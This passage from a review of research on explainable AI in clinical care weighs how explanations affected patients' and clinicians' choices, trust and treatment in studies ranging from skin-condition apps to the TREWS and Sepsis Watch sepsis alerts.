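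A name is useful mainly if it leads to the right action. The AI's list did not significantly improve people's choice of what to do next, such as treating the problem at home or seeing a doctor urgently. Even the dermatologists' list improved it by only about 3 points. People who used the AI's list were also slightly more likely than the comparison group to choose something less urgent than a dermatologist would have (30% compared with 27%).

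Sayres and Liu think this may be because the app gave general information about the condition but not about the severity of the user's case. The same condition can need anything from a cream to an urgent appointment. The designers had also deliberately left users to decide what to do. Better explanations of the diagnosis would not fix this problem, because a person could understand why the app suggested eczema and still not know whether their eczema was infected.

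The trial's comparison of an entire app with a web search can't show what any single part of the app contributed. The textbook pictures probably mattered, because they let people check the suggested condition against the photograph. To measure their effect, researchers would need another group that saw the same list of names without the pictures. The two app groups differed only in the quality of the list, and the better list helped people considerably in naming the condition.

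The same research programme tried an app with 110 people in California who had their own skin problems. They used it in one of four languages and then saw a clinician. They relied heavily on comparing the app's pictures with their skin, and far more could name their condition afterwards, though most still couldn't. The clinicians found the app helpful 92% of the time, partly because they could look at it with the patient. Because the patients saw a clinician next, those who had picked the wrong picture could find out within minutes.

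### Explanations while a diagnosis changes

An explanation may matter more over several weeks of illness than for a single photograph. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had students play patients of an imaginary AI called MediBot. In the first experiment, 80 students reported stomach pain, diarrhoea, fatigue and joint pain. MediBot diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and recommended a diet. The students solved crosswords to mark the time between appointments. Their symptoms improved and then got worse, and after several simulated weeks MediBot ordered tests and changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut.

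MediBot's first diagnosis was wrong, but it was the most likely one given the information it had. One group received no explanation. Another received a tutorial at the start explaining that MediBot begins with the most likely disease and may have to revise its diagnosis. A third received reasons every week, with a chart of how probable each disease was.

The weekly reasons helped most around the change of diagnosis, when ratings in the other groups fell. The tutorial did little to improve satisfaction or trust then, even though it included a warning about this situation. But by the end, both groups given explanations understood better than the group given none that MediBot was eliminating diseases one by one.

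The second experiment, with 113 other students, compared different forms of weekly explanation. In the difficult middle weeks, students were more satisfied when written reasons came with charts or examples of earlier patients. Written reasons alone were mostly no better than no explanation. The format made almost no difference before the crisis and none after MediBot had found the right diagnosis.

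This seems to conflict with the skin experiment, where written reasons had the most influence. But Alam and Mueller measured how people rated the system, while Xu's team measured which diagnosis people chose, and people may well follow reasons they wouldn't call satisfying. The texts also differed, since the students read justifications that the researchers had prepared for an invented illness, while the lay people read a language model's description of the photograph they were shown.

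Alam and Mueller recommend giving explanations mainly at critical moments, because that is when real patients might give up on the system, ignore its advice or ask for a second opinion. The value of preventing this depends on whether the AI corrects its diagnosis. A patient who stays with MediBot for another week gets the right test. But if the AI had never reconsidered, the same charts could have kept him content with a diet that didn't work, when he would have been better off seeing a doctor. Higher satisfaction while the diagnosis is wrong is therefore ambiguous. The experiments didn't let students leave MediBot or refuse the diet, so they can't show how often either would happen.

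### When the doctor uses AI

Many patients will never see an AI's explanation but will learn that their doctor used one. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two experiments in which people in Germany read about four appointments with an eye doctor and imagined being the patient. The appointments included a routine diabetes check and an emergency with a detached retina.

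The first experiment, with 489 people, varied what the AI did. In one version, the doctor used no AI. In another, the software highlighted features in the retinal image and left the diagnosis to the doctor. In a third, it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | AI highlights features | AI also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
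| Trust in the decision | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Feeling that the process neglects the patient's individuality | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.62 | 5.42 |

The first three differences were significant, but the difference in willingness to follow the advice was not. People can apparently trust a decision somewhat less and still intend to act on it, perhaps because ignoring an eye doctor seems riskier than following one who used software.

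The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust only if the doctor viewed it together with the patient's images. If the doctor examined the images alone first, participants trusted the decision about as much as when the AI only highlighted features. Many participants wrote that they worried a mistaken AI could bias the doctor's judgment. The experiments on anchoring suggest that this worry is reasonable, although participants' trust in these vignettes depended on how they imagined the doctor reached the decision, not on how accurate the doctor was.

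This suggests that hospitals may reassure patients more by telling them how the doctor used the AI than by explaining how the AI works. But telling patients that the doctor decides first would be misleading if the software shows its answer from the start.

The vignettes did not mention whether the doctor and the AI agreed. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, by Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, tested how patients respond when they learn that the two disagree. In the experiment, 1,606 American adults imagined having a scan to screen for lung cancer. They read a report and the transcript of a follow-up conversation, then chose between an immediate further scan and a repeat scan in six months.

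| | Radiologist's advice | Followed the radiologist | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | Repeat in six months | 63.0% | 4.57 |
| AI agrees | Repeat in six months | 63.3% | 4.55 |
| AI recommends less testing | Further scan now | 64.5% | 4.63 |
| AI recommends more testing | Repeat in six months | 47.9% | 4.01 |

The AI's agreement did not add to the radiologist's authority. Its disagreement had an effect only when it recommended more testing, in which case about 15 in every 100 participants switched from waiting to an immediate scan. Participants in that group also rated the radiologist lower as a provider, at 6.82 out of 10, compared with 7.45 to 7.58 in the other groups.

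People who generally prefer more medical care reacted most strongly to a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI. The asymmetry is not necessarily a bias, because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. A patient who can't judge which reading is right therefore has some reason to follow the more cautious one.

Still, the result is a problem for radiologists who correctly overrule false alarms. Bettelheim reports that they may also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they reject an AI's advice. A radiologist under pressure from patients and courts may order scans that she thinks are unnecessary, and an explanation that shows her the AI's mistake would not remove that pressure.

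In the experiment, the AI measured a growth of 9 millimetres and the radiologist measured 7, but the radiologist never said why their readings differed. An explanation might make the patient more willing to wait, for example if she could tell him that the software had included part of a blood vessel in its measurement. Madanay and colleagues call for research on how doctors should communicate such disagreements. That research should include cases in which the AI is right, because an articulate doctor can also talk a patient out of a scan he needs.

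### Effects on health behaviour

None of these experiments recorded whether people took a medicine, changed their diet, exercised more or attended a screening appointment because of an explanation. The choice of a lung scan comes closest, but the participants did not have to have the scan, pay for it or wait six months with a growth in their lung. What people say they intend to do is a doubtful substitute for what they do. Even the eye patients' trust and their willingness to follow advice did not change together, and both were measured only by questionnaire.

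A trial of health behaviour would need to compare advice that includes an explanation with the same advice alone, as in the experiments on clinicians. For example, if an app recommends a blood pressure tablet, one group of patients could see only the recommendation, while another also sees which of their readings led to it. Researchers could then check pharmacy records to see who collected the tablets. Comparing an AI-based decision aid with a leaflet would not isolate the effect of the explanation, because such aids usually combine a personal risk estimate with information about the options.

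If 60% of patients took the tablets without the explanation and 65% took them with it, such a trial would need nearly 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also need to identify the patients for whom the advice was wrong, since an explanation that persuades everyone to take a tablet will also persuade those the tablet harms.

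## Observation of explanations in clinical use

In most of the experiments so far, people judged a photograph or a written case and knew that their answer would not affect a patient. Researchers have also watched professionals do tasks close to their daily work, and a few have followed AI systems that hospitals use on real patients. These studies can reveal behaviour that nobody had planned to measure, such as a doctor following half of a recommendation. But in all the studies of live systems described here, everyone saw the explanation, so these studies can't show what people would have done without it.

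### Following part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four sepsis patients from old hospital records. The treatment advice came from a copy of the AI Clinician, a well-known model trained on 18,143 earlier patients. The model sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements. For each group, it estimates which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor gives the best chance of survival.

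The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third, they also saw a SHAP chart. For the fourth, they saw a ranking of five possible treatments that showed how often doctors had chosen each one. They only had to decide whether to start, raise, lower or stop each treatment, or leave it unchanged.

Clinicians who saw the AI's advice made the same choice as the AI on both treatments about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen the advice. With 24 decisions for each display, the difference is about two decisions. Yet those who saw the advice rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than when it came in words alone. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so some of that increase may reflect growing familiarity with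 the system.

The recordings of what the clinicians said show how little the agreement rate reveals about the AI's influence. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

| Group | Clinicians | Decisions the AI did not affect | Decisions changed fully to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the advice | 7 | 21 of 21 | 0 |
| Negotiated with it | 12 | 18 of 36 | 6 |
| Took all of it or none | 3 | 6 of 9 | 3 |
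| Trusted at least part of it every time | 2 | 0 of 6 | 3 |

The clinicians agreed with the AI in about 30 of the 72 decisions but fully changed their minds to match it in only 12, so much of the agreement was probably coincidence. Measuring agreement can also understate the AI's influence, because a clinician who took its advice on fluids but rejected its advice on the vasopressor counted as disagreeing.

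Clinicians negotiated over the AI's advice in several ways. One doctor agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours. Another was glad to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid once its general plan matched the doctor's own. Clinicians were more open to unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable. One saw the choice between fluids and a vasopressor as "a coin toss anyway" and so accepted the vasopressor.

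Nobody knows whether such compromises help patients. The model estimates the value of a complete combination of treatments, so its estimate doesn't apply to a plan that follows the AI on fluids and the doctor on vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues also had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, and they deliberately chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

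The SHAP chart also explained the advice poorly. It showed which measurements had put the patient in a particular group, but not why the model preferred one treatment for that group. One clinician asked why a low level of urea in the blood would be a reason to start fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't show the reason, and the clinician rejected the advice. Clinicians can mistake a faithful explanation of one step in a model for an explanation of the whole recommendation.

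Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. One clinician said they would settle a disagreement with the AI about fluids by raising the patient's legs, which briefly sends more blood to the heart, to see whether fluids are likely to help. A system for this decision might do more good by prompting the doctor to do this test than by adding detail about the model.

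### Checking sleep recordings

Clinicians can check some AI output directly against the recording it came from. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who score overnight sleep recordings for arousals. These are brief sleep disturbances, visible in the brain's electrical activity, that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Scoring is slow, and experts often disagree.

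The scorers worked sometimes alone, sometimes with an AI that gave no reasons, and sometimes with a transparent version. For each suspected arousal, the transparent version showed which recorded signals had contributed most to the detection, in a 60-second window around it. It also displayed the model's confidence. Some of the help was available from the start, and some came only as a check after the scorer had finished.

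When scorers marked the recording first and then used the AI to check their work, the transparent version improved their median performance at finding individual arousals by about 30% compared with the version that gave no reasons. This is one of the more favourable results for explanations, and it comes from scorers doing their usual work. They can use the display to examine the places where they and the AI differ, and check those places against the signals.

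But eight people is a very small sample, and the transparent version showed confidence scores as well as reasons, so either could have produced the gain. The comparison with unaided scoring has a different weakness. People with AI did better than people without it, but Kraft and colleagues judged them by the same clinical standard used to train the AI. Anyone who follows an AI will move closer to the standard it was trained on, whether or not that standard is the best one.

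Both the transparent version and the later check took more time. Most scorers preferred to have help from the start, which was faster, although the later check gave better results. A sleep laboratory with a long waiting list might reasonably make the same choice. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

### An assistant for long-term patients

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an assistant called AICare with 16 clinicians. Some treated patients with end-stage kidney disease, and others assessed the risk of premature birth. Early in the design process, clinicians had rejected a risk score on its own because it did not show how the patient's condition had developed.

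AICare draws the patient's risk as a line over successive visits. A list beside the line shows the most influential factors, and a clinician can click on one to see how it has changed. The screen also compares the patient with others and includes a recommendation written by a language model.

Clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses with AICare, but they were about as accurate as in the baseline condition. The added confidence would help doctors who had been hesitating over correct decisions, but it could also stop doctors from asking for a second opinion when they need one. AICare's explanations were part of a larger package, so the study can't show which part made the work feel easier.

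Senior clinicians explored the data more actively than junior ones and took slightly longer. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as challenging the AI's logic and the juniors as using the display to organise their analysis. This nearly reverses the common assumption that explanations are mainly for beginners. If junior clinicians accept the list of factors as a guide to what matters, they are less likely to notice when the list is wrong. But the seniors' extra clicks are only weak evidence of better checking, since they did not clearly improve accuracy.

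### Where ward managers looked

Eye tracking can show whether people look at an explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom plan shifts as ward managers or their assistants. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses while using a prototype that suggested changes to a monthly schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people were due to work. Each person judged six suggestions with explanations and six without.

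The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The program scores a schedule by its staffing problems and broken rules, and each explanation named the part of the score that the change would improve most.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
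| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

With explanations, planners looked at the schedule relatively less. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the explanations replaced checking and served mainly as reassurance. This interpretation has some merit, because a planner can only check a claim about overstaffing by looking at the schedule. Most planners who engaged with the explanations also called them useful, although they accepted no more suggestions with explanations than without.

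The gaze data don't show that people checked the schedule less carefully. Reading the added explanations would reduce the schedule's share of viewing time even if people examined it just as closely. They still spent nearly two thirds of their time on it, and the fall in the number of seconds they spent there was not statistically reliable. The study also counted how many suggestions people accepted, not whether they accepted the good ones, so it can't show whether looking at the schedule less was efficient or careless.

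Three participants never noticed the explanations. A trust questionnaire would have recorded their answers as reactions to explained advice, and a log of what the software displayed would have counted them as having seen the explanations. In the melanoma experiment that tracked eye movements, people looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, but it was unclear what they were checking.

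The prototype also forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, with a shaded band showing the uncertainty. A wider band meant a less certain forecast, but many participants looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even though an on-screen note explained how to read it. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of seven when the band appeared. Clinicians have asked for information about uncertainty since the earliest interviews, but these planners often misread it, and one asked what to do with it. With a message such as "plan one spare nurse for Tuesday night", planners would at least know what to do.

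### Sepsis alerts without reasons

Sepsis Watch looks for early sepsis in emergency patients at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. The team that built it made the unusual choice not to explain its predictions. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasons. Doctors don't fully understand how sepsis develops, and experts often disagree about who has it. The team also doubted that anyone could reliably describe how a deep neural network had combined so many measurements.

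The system calculates each patient's risk every hour. A specialist nurse watches the results on a tablet and calls the emergency doctor about anyone at high risk. An earlier alert had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications, so the team wanted a person to screen the new ones.

The tablet shows a risk category and some facts about the patient that clinicians chose as relevant. These facts do not explain why the model assigned that category. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to the label on a medicine, describes the data behind the model, its accuracy and the uses to avoid. It also states that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

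The nurses soon began to read through the patient's record before phoning the doctor, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The designers had not planned this step, which one nurse called "due diligence". The doctors never saw the tablet, so any reasons they heard came from a nurse who had looked for signs of sepsis in the record.

This checking was useful because only about one in five patients above the high-risk threshold had sepsis. A nurse who found nothing suspicious could tell the doctor so. But her reasons might have little to do with why the model flagged the patient, and she may find signs of sepsis more easily after a sepsis alert. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output needn't be explainable, but that a clinical decision still needs a justification, which people supplied at Duke.

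The team built confidence in other ways, by training the model on the hospital's own patients, running it silently for three months, and presenting both its successes and its failures at staff meetings. The clinical leads set targets for improvement and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A separately funded anthropologist, who carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, found that staff may have trusted the model too much at first, then adjusted as they gained experience.

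The study shows that a hospital can bring a model without explanations into routine care. It doesn't establish that explanations would have made no difference, because nobody at Duke used a version with them. Most of the study's authors had helped build the system, so they saw its introduction closely but had a stake in its success.

### Sepsis alerts with starred measurements

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, explains each alert on a page that lists the patient's measurements, with a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changes.

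Like LIME in the invented sepsis example, this method can miss measurements that give the same information. If high lactate or a fast heart rate alone were enough to raise the risk, the method might not put a star beside either one for a patient who had both.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a community hospital. None fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. Some were curious, but they didn't think knowing the system's logic for a particular patient would change their decision. They also had little time to explore features such as the importance of each measurement.

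They had come to trust TREWS by seeing how it behaved with different patients, much as the intensive-care staff in Rahman's interviews expected to do with their prototype. Recommendations from colleagues and department heads and studies of the system also mattered. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies were like the ones in his or her department.

After feedback from clinicians, the designers had delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that doctors could easily check the alert at the bedside. The delay gives up some of the early warning that a predictive model could offer. But an alert for a patient who looks well is hard to believe, and a star beside a normal-looking value probably wouldn't make it much more convincing.

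The interviews are good evidence of what these clinicians noticed and remembered, but weaker evidence that the stars had no effect, because people often can't say what influenced them. The physicians in Prinster's X-ray experiment, for example, seemed unaware that marked areas made them agree faster. The 20 clinicians interviewed also did not include any who had stopped using TREWS or never started.

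### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

Over about two years in five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89% of them, and on 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. By comparison, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model.

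Several studies have linked sepsis alerts to better care:

| System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS in five hospitals | Alerts that clinicians confirmed within three hours, against those they dismissed or left longer | First antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner |
| A deep-learning model in two emergency departments | After its introduction, against before | Deaths in hospital from sepsis down by 1.9 percentage points |
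| A machine-learning alert in Thailand | Alert against usual care, assigned at random to groups | 68% of sepsis patients given antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% |

Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues also reported in 2022 that fewer patients died when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours, but the quick confirmation may not be the reason. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for sepsis patients who lacked the typical symptoms. A patient with obvious sepsis is likely to get both a quick confirmation and quick antibiotics, even if the alert has no effect. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and severity of illness, but they couldn't adjust for things a doctor sees at the bedside that never enter the record. A doctor who confirms sepsis has also usually just decided to treat it, so the confirmation may result from that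 decision rather than cause it.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* avoids this problem by comparing all the patients from two periods in two emergency departments. It also found a 5-point rise in how often staff completed the recommended set of treatments. But staffing, training or the mix of patients may have changed between the periods too.

The Thai trial is the strongest of these studies because random assignment makes such differences unlikely to explain the result. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews it among 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened to real patients or their care. The trial doesn't show that an explanation led to faster treatment, because it compared having an alert with having none. Doctors might have acted sooner simply because the alert drew their attention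 to the patient.

It is also hard to tell which part of TREWS helped, because its hospitals got a new model, the starred measurements, a treatment checklist, training sessions and a team that answered questions, all at about the same time. The stars seem one of the less likely candidates, since clinicians said they had little time for such details. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes clinicians' involvement in the design as a major reason TREWS did better than the Epic model, but notes that the two systems differ in too many ways to name a single cause.

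### How often anyone reads the reasons

Clinicians entered their judgments of TREWS alerts on the page that held the starred list, so they had the explanation in front of them for 89% of alerts. The TREWS records don't show whether they read it, how long they looked, or whether it changed their minds. Having an explanation on the screen is a poor measure of its use, as shown by the three participants in the scheduling study who missed the explanations.

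Rollwagen and colleagues describe one deployed system for which researchers related the use of explanations to an outcome. Shia and colleagues introduced scheduling software for 156 nurses that predicted workload and explained its predictions with SHAP. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. The explanations may have made them more satisfied, or nurses who already liked the software may have explored more of it. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of whether nurses noticed wrong predictions.

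It is still unclear how often clinicians open explanations in routine care and how long they spend on them. It is also unclear whether any hospital has run a live trial that randomised the explanations while giving everyone the same alerts.

A hospital with a system like TREWS could run such a trial fairly easily. The software would raise every alert as usual, but a randomly chosen half of the clinicians would see the list of measurements without the stars. If clinicians had to click a button to see the full list, the software could also record who opened it and whether they did so mainly when they doubted the alert.

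In the five TREWS hospitals, clinicians confirmed about 71% of the alerts they judged for patients who turned out to have sepsis. If stars raised that share to 76%, a trial would need about 2,400 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more because it would assign clinicians, rather than individual alerts, to groups. The five hospitals had about 8,000 sepsis patients with alerts in the two years. The trial would also have to measure how often clinicians confirmed alerts for patients without sepsis, because stars that raised both rates equally would only have made the alerts more persuasive.
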